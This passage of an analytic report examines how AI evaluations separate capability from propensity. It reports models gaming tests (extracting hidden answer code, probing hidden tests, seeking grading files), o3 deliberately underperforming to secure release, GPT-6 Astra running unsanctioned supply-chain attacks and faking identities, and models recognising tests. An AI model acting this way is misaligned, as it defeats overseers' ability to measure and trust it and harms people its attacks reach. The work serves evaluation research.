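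Klehe and Anderson tested this explanation by asking students to spend an hour and a half looking up computer hardware on two retailers' websites and typing in the prices. The researchers designed the task to be tiring and blocked the quick-search function. Eight students left early because they found it too boring or too strenuous. The 138 who provided usable results worked harder under the maximum conditions, and their performance then depended less on effort and more on knowledge and search skill.

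*Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) found a similar pattern in a business school. Students rated how well their classmates worked in teams, and a five-day period served as the test of maximum performance. Ability alone predicted maximum performance, while ability and motivation both predicted typical performance. Ability and motivation are different concepts, but they did not vary independently in this group, where their measures had a correlation of 0.44. Klehe and Latham had expected ability to affect motivation, because people are less likely to choose a course of action if they don't believe it will get them what they want.

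A capability test is supposed to measure an AI system's maximum performance. The evaluator can try to reproduce the conditions used in tests of people by giving the system clear instructions and enough time. Those conditions work on people because most people want to do well when tested, though a man who hopes to be found unfit for military service has no reason to do his best in the eye test. An evaluator cannot assume that a language model will do its best just because a prompt tells it to or because it recognises a test.

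### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

If a system reliably succeeds at a task, and the evaluator has ruled out luck, memorised answers and shortcuts, the system can do the task. Failure is much harder to interpret. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis". The question may have been ambiguous, the model may have had an unlucky run, or the scoring software may have marked a correct answer wrong. Evaluators can deal with these problems by repeating the test, using many similar items and checking the scoring.

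Repeating a test doesn't help when the same thing causes the failure every time. If a model refuses a question, asking it a hundred times may produce a hundred refusals. A poor prompt or the lack of a necessary tool affects every run in the same way. A system that deliberately underperforms may also do so on every run. All these failures look like consistent inability in a table of scores.

People who make the inability argument for safety infer from failed tests that a system cannot cause a catastrophe. The argument needs at least one premise about the system's inclinations, namely that the system was trying to do the tasks it failed.

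For some dangerous abilities, the evaluator cannot ethically run the most informative test. For example, a system may be able to work out how to make a harmful chemical without revealing that ability in any test that is safe to run. Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing harmless tasks with a similar structure and extrapolating from the results, just as engineers estimate the strength of a material without pulling it apart. An added advantage is that a model should be less likely to refuse a harmless task. The main scientific challenge, in their view, is to find a scale of difficulty that applies equally to the harmless and the dangerous tasks.

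Tests of propensity have a similar asymmetry. If a system deletes its own logs to hide a mistake, the evaluator has evidence that it tends to do so in that context. If it doesn't, the evaluator has learnt little about contexts in which the incentive might be stronger. Even an unsafe act is limited evidence if testers provoked it by searching for the worst prompts they could find because, as Voudouris and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether the system would do the same in ordinary situations.

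It is therefore easier to show that a dangerous capability or propensity is present than that it is absent, but a developer usually wants to show that it is absent before releasing a system.

### Eleven hours, 71 or more than 270

METR's capability estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026, depended heavily on how the evaluators counted cheating (METR, 2026). METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it would complete half the time. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

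METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests that would decide its score.

METR calculated the horizon under three rules.

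| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Question behind the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | How long a task does the model complete by permitted means, given how often it cheats? |
| Discard | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | How long a task does it complete when it attempts the work honestly? |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None published | How long a task does it get through by any means, including cheating? |

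The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. In a hypothetical set of ten runs of a long task, a model solves the task honestly three times, makes an honest attempt and fails twice, and cheats its way to a passing score five times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs (three of the remaining five), and 80% if cheating counts as success.

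METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which makes sense for an employer who needs the work done properly. But the resulting score can understate ability, just as a student given zero for copying in an exam might have known some of the answers. The score also depends on how often the model cheats, which METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence. A change of wording could therefore raise or lower the score without changing what the model can do.

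Discarding the cheating runs is closest to Harding and Sharadin's procedure, if the capability being measured is solving the tasks by permitted means. This works well if the remaining runs are typical. But a model may cheat most on tasks it would otherwise fail, and then the remaining runs make it look too capable. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The resulting interval is very wide, with an upper end of 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

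If cheating counts as success, the score includes the model's skill at finding weaknesses in the test. That skill could matter a great deal to someone worried about hacking. But code that exposes one benchmark's hidden tests will not finish a month's engineering work for a customer, so the 270-hour score doesn't show that the model could do a job of that length without cheating.

METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results, and the middle one is based on too little data. The lowest, like the others, depends on whether METR found the cheating and how it counted the runs where it did. METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, so the top of the range was less than five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, changing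 only how runs with cheating are counted changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20.

The rule also affects how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a score of 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A score of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both.

METR still concluded, from other evidence, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. That evidence included further benchmark results shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication because it drew on confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust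 formal oversight.

### Deliberate underperformance

A system can appear more capable than it is by cheating, or less capable by deliberately underperforming. Underperformance can be harder to detect, because a deliberate wrong answer may look just like a mistake, whereas METR could find signs of cheating in its records.

Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test has difficulty with such cases. A pupil who wants to stay out of the advanced maths class might make every answer in the entrance exam one too high. His answers change when the numbers change and stay the same when the teacher rewords the question, so by the behavioural test he is trying to add. Since all his answers are wrong, the test would also imply that he can't add, although he could hardly be wrong by exactly one each time if he couldn't. The broader definition can handle this case, because the best explanation of his answers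 is that he adds correctly and then changes the result. But the teacher would have to think of that explanation, and a less regular pattern of mistakes would give her less evidence for it.

AI models have underperformed on purpose in experiments designed to give them a reason to. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a scenario in which a model finds a document suggesting that too high a score in chemistry would prevent its release. OpenAI's o3 sometimes reasoned in writing that it should get some of the questions wrong, and then did so. The scenario was artificial, so the result shows that a model can behave this way but gives little idea of how often models do so in real evaluations. METR's 2026 report on GPT-5.6 Sol describes cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour but mentions no deliberate underperformance.

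Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied whether evaluators could detect hidden ability and recover it. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training the underperforming models on a single correct demonstration of the task, however, was enough to restore their full performance. Training sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been hiding ability.

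For an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, recovering the ability matters more than catching the deception, so the result is encouraging. But the researchers had trained the models to underperform, and a system that came to underperform in some other way might respond differently. The method also needs a correct demonstration, which may not exist for problems that no human expert has solved.

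Training can also create a new ability. Harding and Sharadin treat the trained model as, strictly speaking, a different model. But they argue that if the ability takes very little training to produce, compared with what went into the original model, this is indirect evidence that the original already had it. They suggest that the amount of training required could also measure how hard the ability is to bring out. There is no sharp line between uncovering a skill and teaching it, but the distinction hardly matters for some decisions. If outsiders will be able to train the model, its developer needs to know what it could do after a little training, whether or not it could do it before.

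### How much can an evaluator avoid assuming?

In the invented example of ten runs, the model solved the task honestly three times, failed honestly twice and cheated five times. If it had made an honest attempt on all ten runs, it could have solved anywhere from none to all of the five in which it cheated, so its success rate would have been between 30% and 80%. The evaluator can state that range without assuming anything about how those five runs would have gone. The width of the range, 50 percentage points, is the share of runs in which the model did not make an honest attempt.

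A single figure within the range needs a further assumption. The figure of 60%, for example, assumes that the model would have done as well on the runs in which it cheated as on the others. The same reasoning applies to refusals. A model that refuses one question in a hundred leaves the evaluator with only a small gap to fill, whereas one that refuses most of them leaves the evaluator with little more than a guess. (For time horizons, the limits are less tidy, because the estimate also depends on the curve that METR fits to the results.)

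The range assumes that the evaluator can recognise an honest attempt. If the two apparently honest failures were deliberate, the model might have been able to succeed every time, and the upper limit would rise to 100%. The lower limit would stay at 30%, because it depends only on the three successes. An evaluator can therefore establish a system's minimum capability while assuming almost nothing about its propensities, but establishing its maximum requires assuming that the system was trying, or that further training would have brought out any ability it was holding back.

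For many tasks, it is safe to assume that a model is trying to do well. Developers don't train models to refuse to translate a menu, and a model has no obvious incentive to translate one badly. The assumption is least safe in tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, where developers train models to refuse and a high score may delay a release. These are also the tests in which developers most need an upper limit on what the model can do.

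## Can a tendency to behave safely be measured apart from ability?

Tests of conduct often count the harmful acts that a system completes. That count depends on both how often the system attempts harm and how often it succeeds when it tries. Suppose one burglar tries ten houses in a year and gets into one, while another tries a single house and gets in. The police record one burglary for each, although the first is much more persistent and much less skilled.

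### Attempts and successes

For harm that a system sets out to cause, the relationship is

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt).

As in Harding and Sharadin's account, "attempt" means only that the system's outputs are directed at the act, whether or not the system wants anything.

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported on whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the scope of simulated security tests. One such attack is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker slips malicious code into software that other people's programs depend on, so the victims install it themselves. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had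 switched off the software that normally blocks this activity.

The figures fit very different combinations of tendency and skill, so they don't show that GPT-6 Astra is more than four times as inclined to attack as GPT-5.6 Sol. The splits in this table are all hypothetical.

| | Astra: attempts | Astra: success per attempt | Sol: attempts | Sol: success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tendency, different skill | 30% | 97% | 30% | 21% |
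| Same skill, different tendency | 49% | 60% | 10.5% | 60% |
| Sol more inclined, Astra more skilled | 40% | 73% | 63% | 10% |

Each row gives 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, apart from rounding. The completed attacks only set a minimum for each attempt rate, since a model cannot complete more attacks than it attempts.

Help Net Security's account gives no attempt rates, but it quotes AISI as finding that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities, including creating fake identities to deceive developers, at a higher rate than the older models. That suggests that Astra also made more attempts. However, a more skilled model may get further into each attack and so have more opportunity to carry out these activities.

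Other tests show that GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. In December 2026, AISI published a test in which it told models to take control of a simulated company network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports results for one set of hacking tasks. Astra's success rate was 63% on the easy challenges and 30% on the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for Sol.

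Astra completed supply-chain attacks about 4.6 times as often as Sol. If Astra were 4.5 times as likely to succeed at an attack it attempted, as on Irregular's easy challenges, the two models would have attempted attacks at almost the same rate. If it were only twice as likely to succeed, as on the medium challenges, Astra would have attempted attacks about 2.3 times as often as Sol. Neither ratio necessarily applies to supply-chain attacks, so these results don't settle how much of the difference is due to tendency.

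Evaluators can avoid the problem by counting attempts. In July 2026, AISI counted attempts to cheat in its hacking tests, defining cheating as doing something forbidden or out of scope to finish the task. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs included an attempt to cheat, compared with 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

But it isn't always clear when an attempt begins. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. An evaluator has to decide whether a request for permission counts as an attempt, restraint or neither.

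Attempts also depend partly on ability. Someone who doesn't know that locks can be picked will never try to pick one. A system may therefore make few attempts because it didn't notice the opportunity, and a more capable successor with the same inclinations could make more.

### Varying the demands and the incentives

Voudouris and colleagues propose tests designed to measure ability and inclination separately. The quantity to be measured is p(v | context, system), the probability that a given system shows behaviour v in a given context. The evaluator keeps the system the same, changes one feature of the context at a time and records how the probability changes.

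Capabilities and propensities both have this form, but different features of the context matter for each. Voudouris and colleagues use arithmetic as their example of a capability. The evaluator would vary the number of steps in a sum, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. These features are demands, because they make a correct answer harder to reach.

Their example of a propensity is whether a system gives advice that its rules forbid. The evaluator would vary how much moral justification the user gives, how urgent the request seems, how vulnerable the user seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring. They call these features incentives. Changing them doesn't make the advice any harder to write, but may make the system more or less likely to write it.

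The result is a curve rather than a single score. For arithmetic, it might show that a system is nearly always right on problems of up to six steps and gets rapidly worse on longer ones. For forbidden advice, it might show that a system refuses nearly everyone except users who claim to be in an emergency.

In their four-step method, the evaluator first specifies which system the result will describe, since a bare model and a product with safety filters can behave differently. Second, she states which features of the context she expects to affect the behaviour. Third, before testing anything, she puts each feature on a scale, such as the number of steps in a sum. Finally, she varies the features systematically, repeats each test several times and estimates how the probability of the behaviour changes.

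Setting the scales in advance prevents circular reasoning. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can estimate each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the same table of results. A question counts as difficult because many systems got it wrong, and a system counts as able because it got difficult questions right. Voudouris and colleagues object that these estimates don't explain what makes a question difficult, and that adding a stronger system to the table changes them. They accept the method where a theory predicts difficulty independently, as psychologists' theories of memory sometimes do.

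Most evaluators take a simpler approach, measuring capability with an average benchmark score and propensity with red-teaming, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour. Voudouris and colleagues argue that neither method measures a disposition. They compare a benchmark average to taking the temperature of tea with eight makeshift indicators, including a piece of chocolate, two people's hands and some tubes of unknown liquid. If five of the eight react, the tea has a "temperature" of 62.5%. Hotter tea would make more of them react, but the number depends on which indicators were used and cannot be extended to anything hotter than the tests covered.

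A score of 62.5% on a mathematics benchmark has the same defects. It doesn't show whether the system fails on long problems, unfamiliar ones or ones with large numbers. Voudouris and colleagues also cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which found that nearly half were meant to measure something whose definition was disputed or missing, and that fewer than one in six used a statistical test to support their comparisons.

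They object that red-teaming covers only the hostile prompts testers happen to think of, and that its results can't be combined with a benchmark average in any principled way. If a system does badly in a test of social skills but a red team gets it to scheme in a contrived scenario, it is unclear what to predict about its behaviour elsewhere.

Both practices are still useful for some purposes. A firm that wants an agent for tasks just like those in a benchmark can use the average score directly, and a developer who wants to know whether a safeguard can fail needs only one example of it failing. The alternative also requires knowing what makes problems hard for language models and what prompts them to deceive, and Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a mature theory of either. Their two examples are illustrative and include no results from real systems.

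### When the safe way is hard

The method assumes that an evaluator can change the incentives in a task without changing how hard the task is. But if the safe way of doing a task is hard, that difficulty is itself an incentive to do it unsafely.

An agent might have to reconcile a company's accounts when some receipts are missing. It can search for them or invent the figures. Searching is quick if two receipts are missing, but if two hundred are missing, inventing the figures would save a lot of work. A larger number of missing receipts therefore makes honest bookkeeping more demanding and also increases the incentive to commit fraud.

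An evaluator may therefore be unable to change demands and incentives independently. Capability and propensity are still different concepts, because whether a feature counts as a demand or an incentive depends on the behaviour in question, and honest bookkeeping and fraud are different behaviours.

The problem is worse when evaluators compare systems. Suppose two systems each cheat on 20% of the tasks they cannot solve honestly and never cheat otherwise. On 100 tasks, the weaker system cannot solve 50 honestly, so it cheats on 10. The stronger one cannot solve 10, so it cheats on 2. The stronger system looks five times as honest, although the two have the same tendency to cheat and differ only in ability.

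One remedy is to give each system tasks that are equally hard for it, such as those it solves honestly half the time. The evaluator would then have to measure capability before propensity, and to assume that the system was trying during the capability measurement.

Another remedy is to make the safe route equally easy, or equally useless, for every system. PropensityBench makes it useless.

### A harmful tool that always works

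Sehwag and colleagues reduced the role of skill by making the harmful act very easy. The agent only has to call a ready-made tool that always works. Almost every attempt therefore succeeds, so the rate of harm is nearly the same as the rate of attempts.

The benchmark has 979 scenarios involving hacking, biological and chemical hazards, and self-proliferation, in which an AI system copies itself or gains resources without permission. In each scenario, the agent has a task and two tools, either of which should complete it. The instructions forbid the agent to use one of the tools and describe the damage it would do. The permitted tool always returns an error, with a message that the underlying software is at fault, not the agent's request.

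As long as the agent does not use the forbidden tool, it receives up to twelve messages of increasing pressure from increasingly senior people. Depending on the version, the messages are about deadlines, money, scarce resources, a threat to replace the agent, power it could gain or a lack of oversight. The agent has up to twelve turns before the first message and up to twelve more after each one. The test ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or when the messages run out. A model's score is the share of scenarios in which it uses the forbidden tool at least once.

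The announced deadlines avoid one of the difficulties with incentives, because the message becomes more urgent but the number of turns stays the same. A real deadline would make the task harder by leaving the agent less time to work.

Sehwag and colleagues tested twelve models. These are the results for six of them, with the average for all twelve.

| Model | No pressure messages | Full pressure | Full pressure, tool with a harmless name |
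|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved almost identically without pressure, but under full pressure one misused the tool in about an eighth of the scenarios and the other in more than three quarters. This supports Voudouris and colleagues' view that a propensity is a curve. A single score from a test without pressure would not have shown the largest difference between the two models.

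The last column shows the scores when the forbidden tool had an innocent name, such as "use_synthetic_data" instead of "use_fake_data". The tool still did the same thing, and the instructions still forbade it by name. Sehwag and colleagues attribute the higher scores to shallow alignment, meaning that the models were reacting to alarming words rather than to the consequences.

The name may also affect how easily a model recognises that it is about to break a rule, which depends partly on ability. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, the models correctly said no more than 99% of the time on average. But stating a rule when asked is easier than remembering it halfway through a long job. Some of the misuse could therefore come from forgetting the rule rather than from an inclination to break it, and the score would count both.

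The forbidden tool is also easier to use. It needs no inputs, while the agent may have to gather several pieces of information before it can call the permitted one. A model that is bad at gathering information therefore has an extra reason to choose the forbidden tool. Sehwag and colleagues sensibly tested whether the models could operate the tools, but this doesn't remove the difference in effort.

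Making a harmful act easy may also change what the test measures. GPT-6 Astra's median run against AISI's simulated company network took 42.6 hours. An attack that long gives a system many opportunities to notice that it is doing something wrong and stop, while calling a tool gives it only one. A system might call a forbidden tool once but never complete a two-day attack, or it might avoid a tool with an obvious warning but end up carrying out an attack through a series of small steps. PropensityBench tests a system's willingness to use a dangerous ability supplied as a tool, which may differ from its willingness to use the same ability unaided.

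The average of 46.9% should not be read as a forecast. The safe tool never works, so the agent can only do harm or leave the job unfinished, whereas in an ordinary workplace a person could usually fix the tool or extend the deadline. Giving up doesn't end the test, because the agent then receives the next message, so an agent that behaves well has to hold out up to thirteen times.

Counting any single misuse also raises the score. If an agent had a 0.5% chance of using the forbidden tool on each turn, independently of the others, it would have a 54% chance of using it at least once in 156 turns, the maximum. But most of the misuse didn't build up slowly like this. Models that misused the tool did so at an average pressure level of 2.5 out of 12. For GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B, over 90% of misuse came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages had an effect.

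All twelve models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and several newer generations have replaced them. The tools were simulated, so the results also depend on whether the models treated them as real. The benchmark is better for comparing models under identical conditions than for estimating how often any of them would cause harm.

### Too much and too little

PropensityBench assumes that less of the measured tendency is always better. That is reasonable when the tendency is to use forbidden tools, but not for every tendency. A doctor who takes too many risks is dangerous, and so is one who takes none, because every treatment has some risk.

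*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* builds this into a statistical model. For capabilities, it uses a standard formula, P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into a probability. The probability of success rises with ability and is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The parameter a sets how steeply it rises.

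For a propensity, θ is the system's position on a scale such as risk aversion, which typically runs from −3 (reckless) to 3 (extremely cautious). The system is likely to answer a question correctly if θ falls within that question's band, between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Success is most likely in the middle of the band and less likely further from it in either direction.

One question offers $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. These pay $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the best choice is the 50% chance of $30. An extremely reckless system would choose the 1% chance of $500, and a slightly over-cautious one would take the certain $10. The band for this question runs from −3 to 1.

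The formula multiplies a rising curve by a falling one and divides by a constant:

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here r is half the width of the band, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 is a slope adjusted for that width. In the example, r is 2, so a′ is about 1.65 when a = 1.

- At θ = −1, the middle of the band, both factors on top equal σ(3.30). They cancel with the bottom, and the probability of success is 1.
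- At θ = 1, the upper limit, the factors are 0.999 and 0.5. Dividing their product by 0.93 gives about 0.54.
- At θ = 3, the factors are almost 1 and 0.036, which gives about 0.04.

The division and the adjusted slope prevent a question from being treated as hard just because its band is narrow. Suppose a system has to choose between a red pot containing $100 and a blue pot containing $101. Even a slight preference for red would lead it to choose the wrong pot. If the blue pot contained $200, only a strong preference for red would do so. The band is narrower in the $101 case, but a system with no colour preference should choose the blue pot in both cases, so the curve has to reach 1 in both.

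To estimate a system's propensity, the evaluator asks it a few hundred questions with known bands and finds the value of θ that makes its record of right and wrong answers most probable. The study did this for risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and a tendency to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. It used twelve models, each told to show more or less of each propensity. The instructed and measured levels correlated at 0.9 or higher in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. The scale therefore usually detects shifts that the researchers asked for.

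The method works only if wrong answers are due to the propensity. The researchers therefore made the questions easy, so that lack of ability would seldom be the cause. An evaluator using this method has to assume that the system was able to answer correctly, whereas in a capability test the assumption is that it was trying to.

The assumption that a system is capable is usually easier to check, because evaluators can ask simple questions that the propensity does not affect. But the assumption can still be wrong. When the researchers instructed Llama 3.2 to answer beyond its knowledge, its measured propensity stayed on the cautious side, and they could not tell whether the model was resisting the instruction or was not capable enough to follow it.

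The formula alone doesn't distinguish a propensity from a capability. If a system can never have too much of a propensity, the upper limit becomes infinite and the formula reduces to the standard one for capability. The formula would then be the same for "never uses forbidden tools" as for "good at algebra". Only the meaning of the scale and the evaluator's reasons for placing a question on it make the first a propensity and the second a capability.

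If propensities are real and distinct from abilities, information about them should help predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. The researchers trained one version of their prediction software on how much each question demanded of 18 abilities, and another version that also used the question's propensity bands. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the software ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

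On a set of 360 questions, information about the tendency to overreach raised the average from about 0.68 to 0.69. This tendency should matter here, since half the questions could not be answered from the text provided and the right response was to say so. On six existing benchmarks not designed with propensities in mind, the gain was 0.019, or roughly two more correctly ordered pairs in every hundred, when the software had to predict results on a benchmark it had not seen in training. This gain is statistically significant (p = 0.0068) and appeared for ten of the twelve models. When the software had trained on other questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance.

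These effects are small, but they show that propensities carry some information that the 18 abilities do not, at least for predicting results on unfamiliar tests. The researchers expect propensities to matter more for agents on long tasks and in social situations, but they left that for later work.

Romero and colleagues use the same approach in their battery of 8,376 questions covering 28 propensities. In a typical cooperativeness question, a drone must lift a heavy beam, either in formation with five others or alone. In defining a band, they explicitly assume that the system has no other biases or limits on its ability that would affect the choice.

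Each question in the battery tests for either too much of a propensity or too little, so evaluators have to combine both types to find a system's position. A second language model that checked the questions matched the intended band exactly for 62.1% of those on cooperativeness but only 6.2% of those on psychopathy, though most of its psychopathy answers were within one level. Since it used the same definitions as the model that wrote the questions, even perfect agreement would not show that the bands were right. Researchers can find that out only by testing whether the battery predicts what systems do.

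### Do more capable systems behave more safely?

Even if evaluators can measure tendency and ability separately in one system, the two may still be correlated across systems. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named for the practice of presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, examined this for many of the benchmarks that researchers used to measure safety.

The researchers collected scores for 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and everyday reasoning. They then calculated the weighted combination of scores that best captured how the models differed. This number accounted for 70.8% of the variation, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the rest. They compared the models' ranking on this number with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

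Two tests of alignment with human preferences correlated highly with general capability. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, in which a language model grades answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 0.40 low. They found that many of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated highly with capability.

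A developer could therefore raise many "safety" scores just by training a larger model. But the result depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. People prefer good answers, so a more capable model will naturally do better on a test of which answers they prefer. Neither MT-Bench nor Chatbot Arena tests whether a system keeps to a rule when breaking it would help.

A high correlation with capability also doesn't prove that a benchmark measures capability. Among primary school children, shoe size and reading ability are correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, newer AI models tend to be more capable, and their developers may also have put more work into safety training. Even a perfect measure of the effects of safety training could then be correlated with capability. The rise in compliance that Rabanser and colleagues found over two years of releases could likewise be due to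 greater capability or more safety training.

Some of the correlations were negative. More capable models did worse on tests of sycophancy (repeating back the user's preferred answer) and of the risk that a model could help someone build weapons. These scores are not independent of capability either, since knowing how capable a model is would help predict them.

PropensityBench gave a different result. Sehwag and colleagues compared twelve models' safety scores (100 minus the misuse rate) with the models' LMArena ratings and found a correlation of about 0.10. They concluded that capability is largely decoupled from safety.

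Twelve models are too few to support that conclusion firmly. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.50 to 0.64, so the true correlation could be moderately strong in either direction. Scores varied by about one percentage point or less between repeated evaluations, so noise in the test is unlikely to explain the low correlation.

The choice of capability measure also matters. Ren and colleagues classed Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, as an alignment benchmark and found that its rating tracked capability. The other study used the same rating to measure capability.

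Sehwag and colleagues' results differ more clearly by developer. OpenAI's four models had misuse rates of 10.5% to 46.1%, while Google's three had rates of 68.0% to 79.0%. Size had no consistent effect. The larger Llama 3.1 model misused the tools less often than the smaller one, but Gemini 2.5 Pro misused them more often than the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash. Safe behaviour under pressure may therefore depend heavily on how each company trains its models, though with so few companies the evidence is only suggestive.

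The evidence on a more recent pair of models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, conflicts. In AISI's simulations, Astra, the more capable model, completed far more supply-chain attacks than Sol. But when OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. In OpenAI's tests of web browsing and office work, Astra was also significantly less likely to take actions such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. OpenAI credits changes in training for the improvement, but acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its tests can show.

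Both sets of results could be correct, because systems also cause harm that they were not attempting to cause. An agent may delete the wrong folder because it misread a file name. Adding accidents to the formula gives

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt) + P(no attempt) × P(accident given no attempt).

Greater ability usually makes accidents less likely and attacks more likely to succeed. Even if Astra had the same inclinations as Sol, it could lose less data in office work and complete more attacks in a hacking test. A single safety score that combined these results would depend on how much office work and hacking the evaluation included.

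## Does safe behaviour in tests show how a system will behave in use?

Developers test a system before release to predict what it will do afterwards. Even a perfect measurement of how it tends to behave in tests does not establish how it will behave in use, because its tendencies vary with the situation. Similarly, a restaurant inspector who visits on a quiet Tuesday morning can't be sure how the kitchen is run on a busy Saturday night.

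Safe behaviour in tests predicts safe behaviour in use only if the test situations resemble those in use. The incentives must also be similar, since a cook has more reason to skip hygiene steps when the restaurant is full. And the system must not change its behaviour because it is being tested, as kitchen staff might clean more carefully if they recognised an inspector.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a system's recognition that it is probably in a test. Invented data, tools that give inconsistent answers and obstacles that look designed to provoke bad behaviour can all reveal a test. Each generation of OpenAI's models notices such clues more easily than the last, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), so an environment that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to the next. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese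 AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the same ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evaluators can count how often that reasoning mentions a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), of Apollo Research, reports that the rate rose quickly, from about 2% of cases early on to 20.6% in an experiment with reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Some models also searched for the files that would be used to grade them.

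Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses cases where it recognises a test without saying so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no mention of tests in the reasoning of most of the models it examined. An evaluator can ask a model afterwards whether it was in a test, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the answer doesn't show whether the model had recognised the test while it was working. The model may recognise the test only when it is asked.

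Researchers can also check whether a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, differ between test prompts and ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of six models. In every model, the classifier separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. This shows that the models represent the difference somewhere, but not that it affects their behaviour.

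Anthropic tries to detect awareness that does affect behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, explains the method used for the company's recent models. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each test transcript, and a judge gives it a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect recognition of the test to a concrete choice. The share of transcripts with such a score was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic described in a report of November 2026. (These figures are not comparable with the 20.6% above, which came from different tests and a different method.)

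The report on Mythos 5.2 does not estimate how much awareness changed the model's behaviour or in which direction, and cheema argues that readers therefore can't tell how much to discount the safety results. A score of 6 could mean that the model became more careful or that it stopped taking the situation seriously.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

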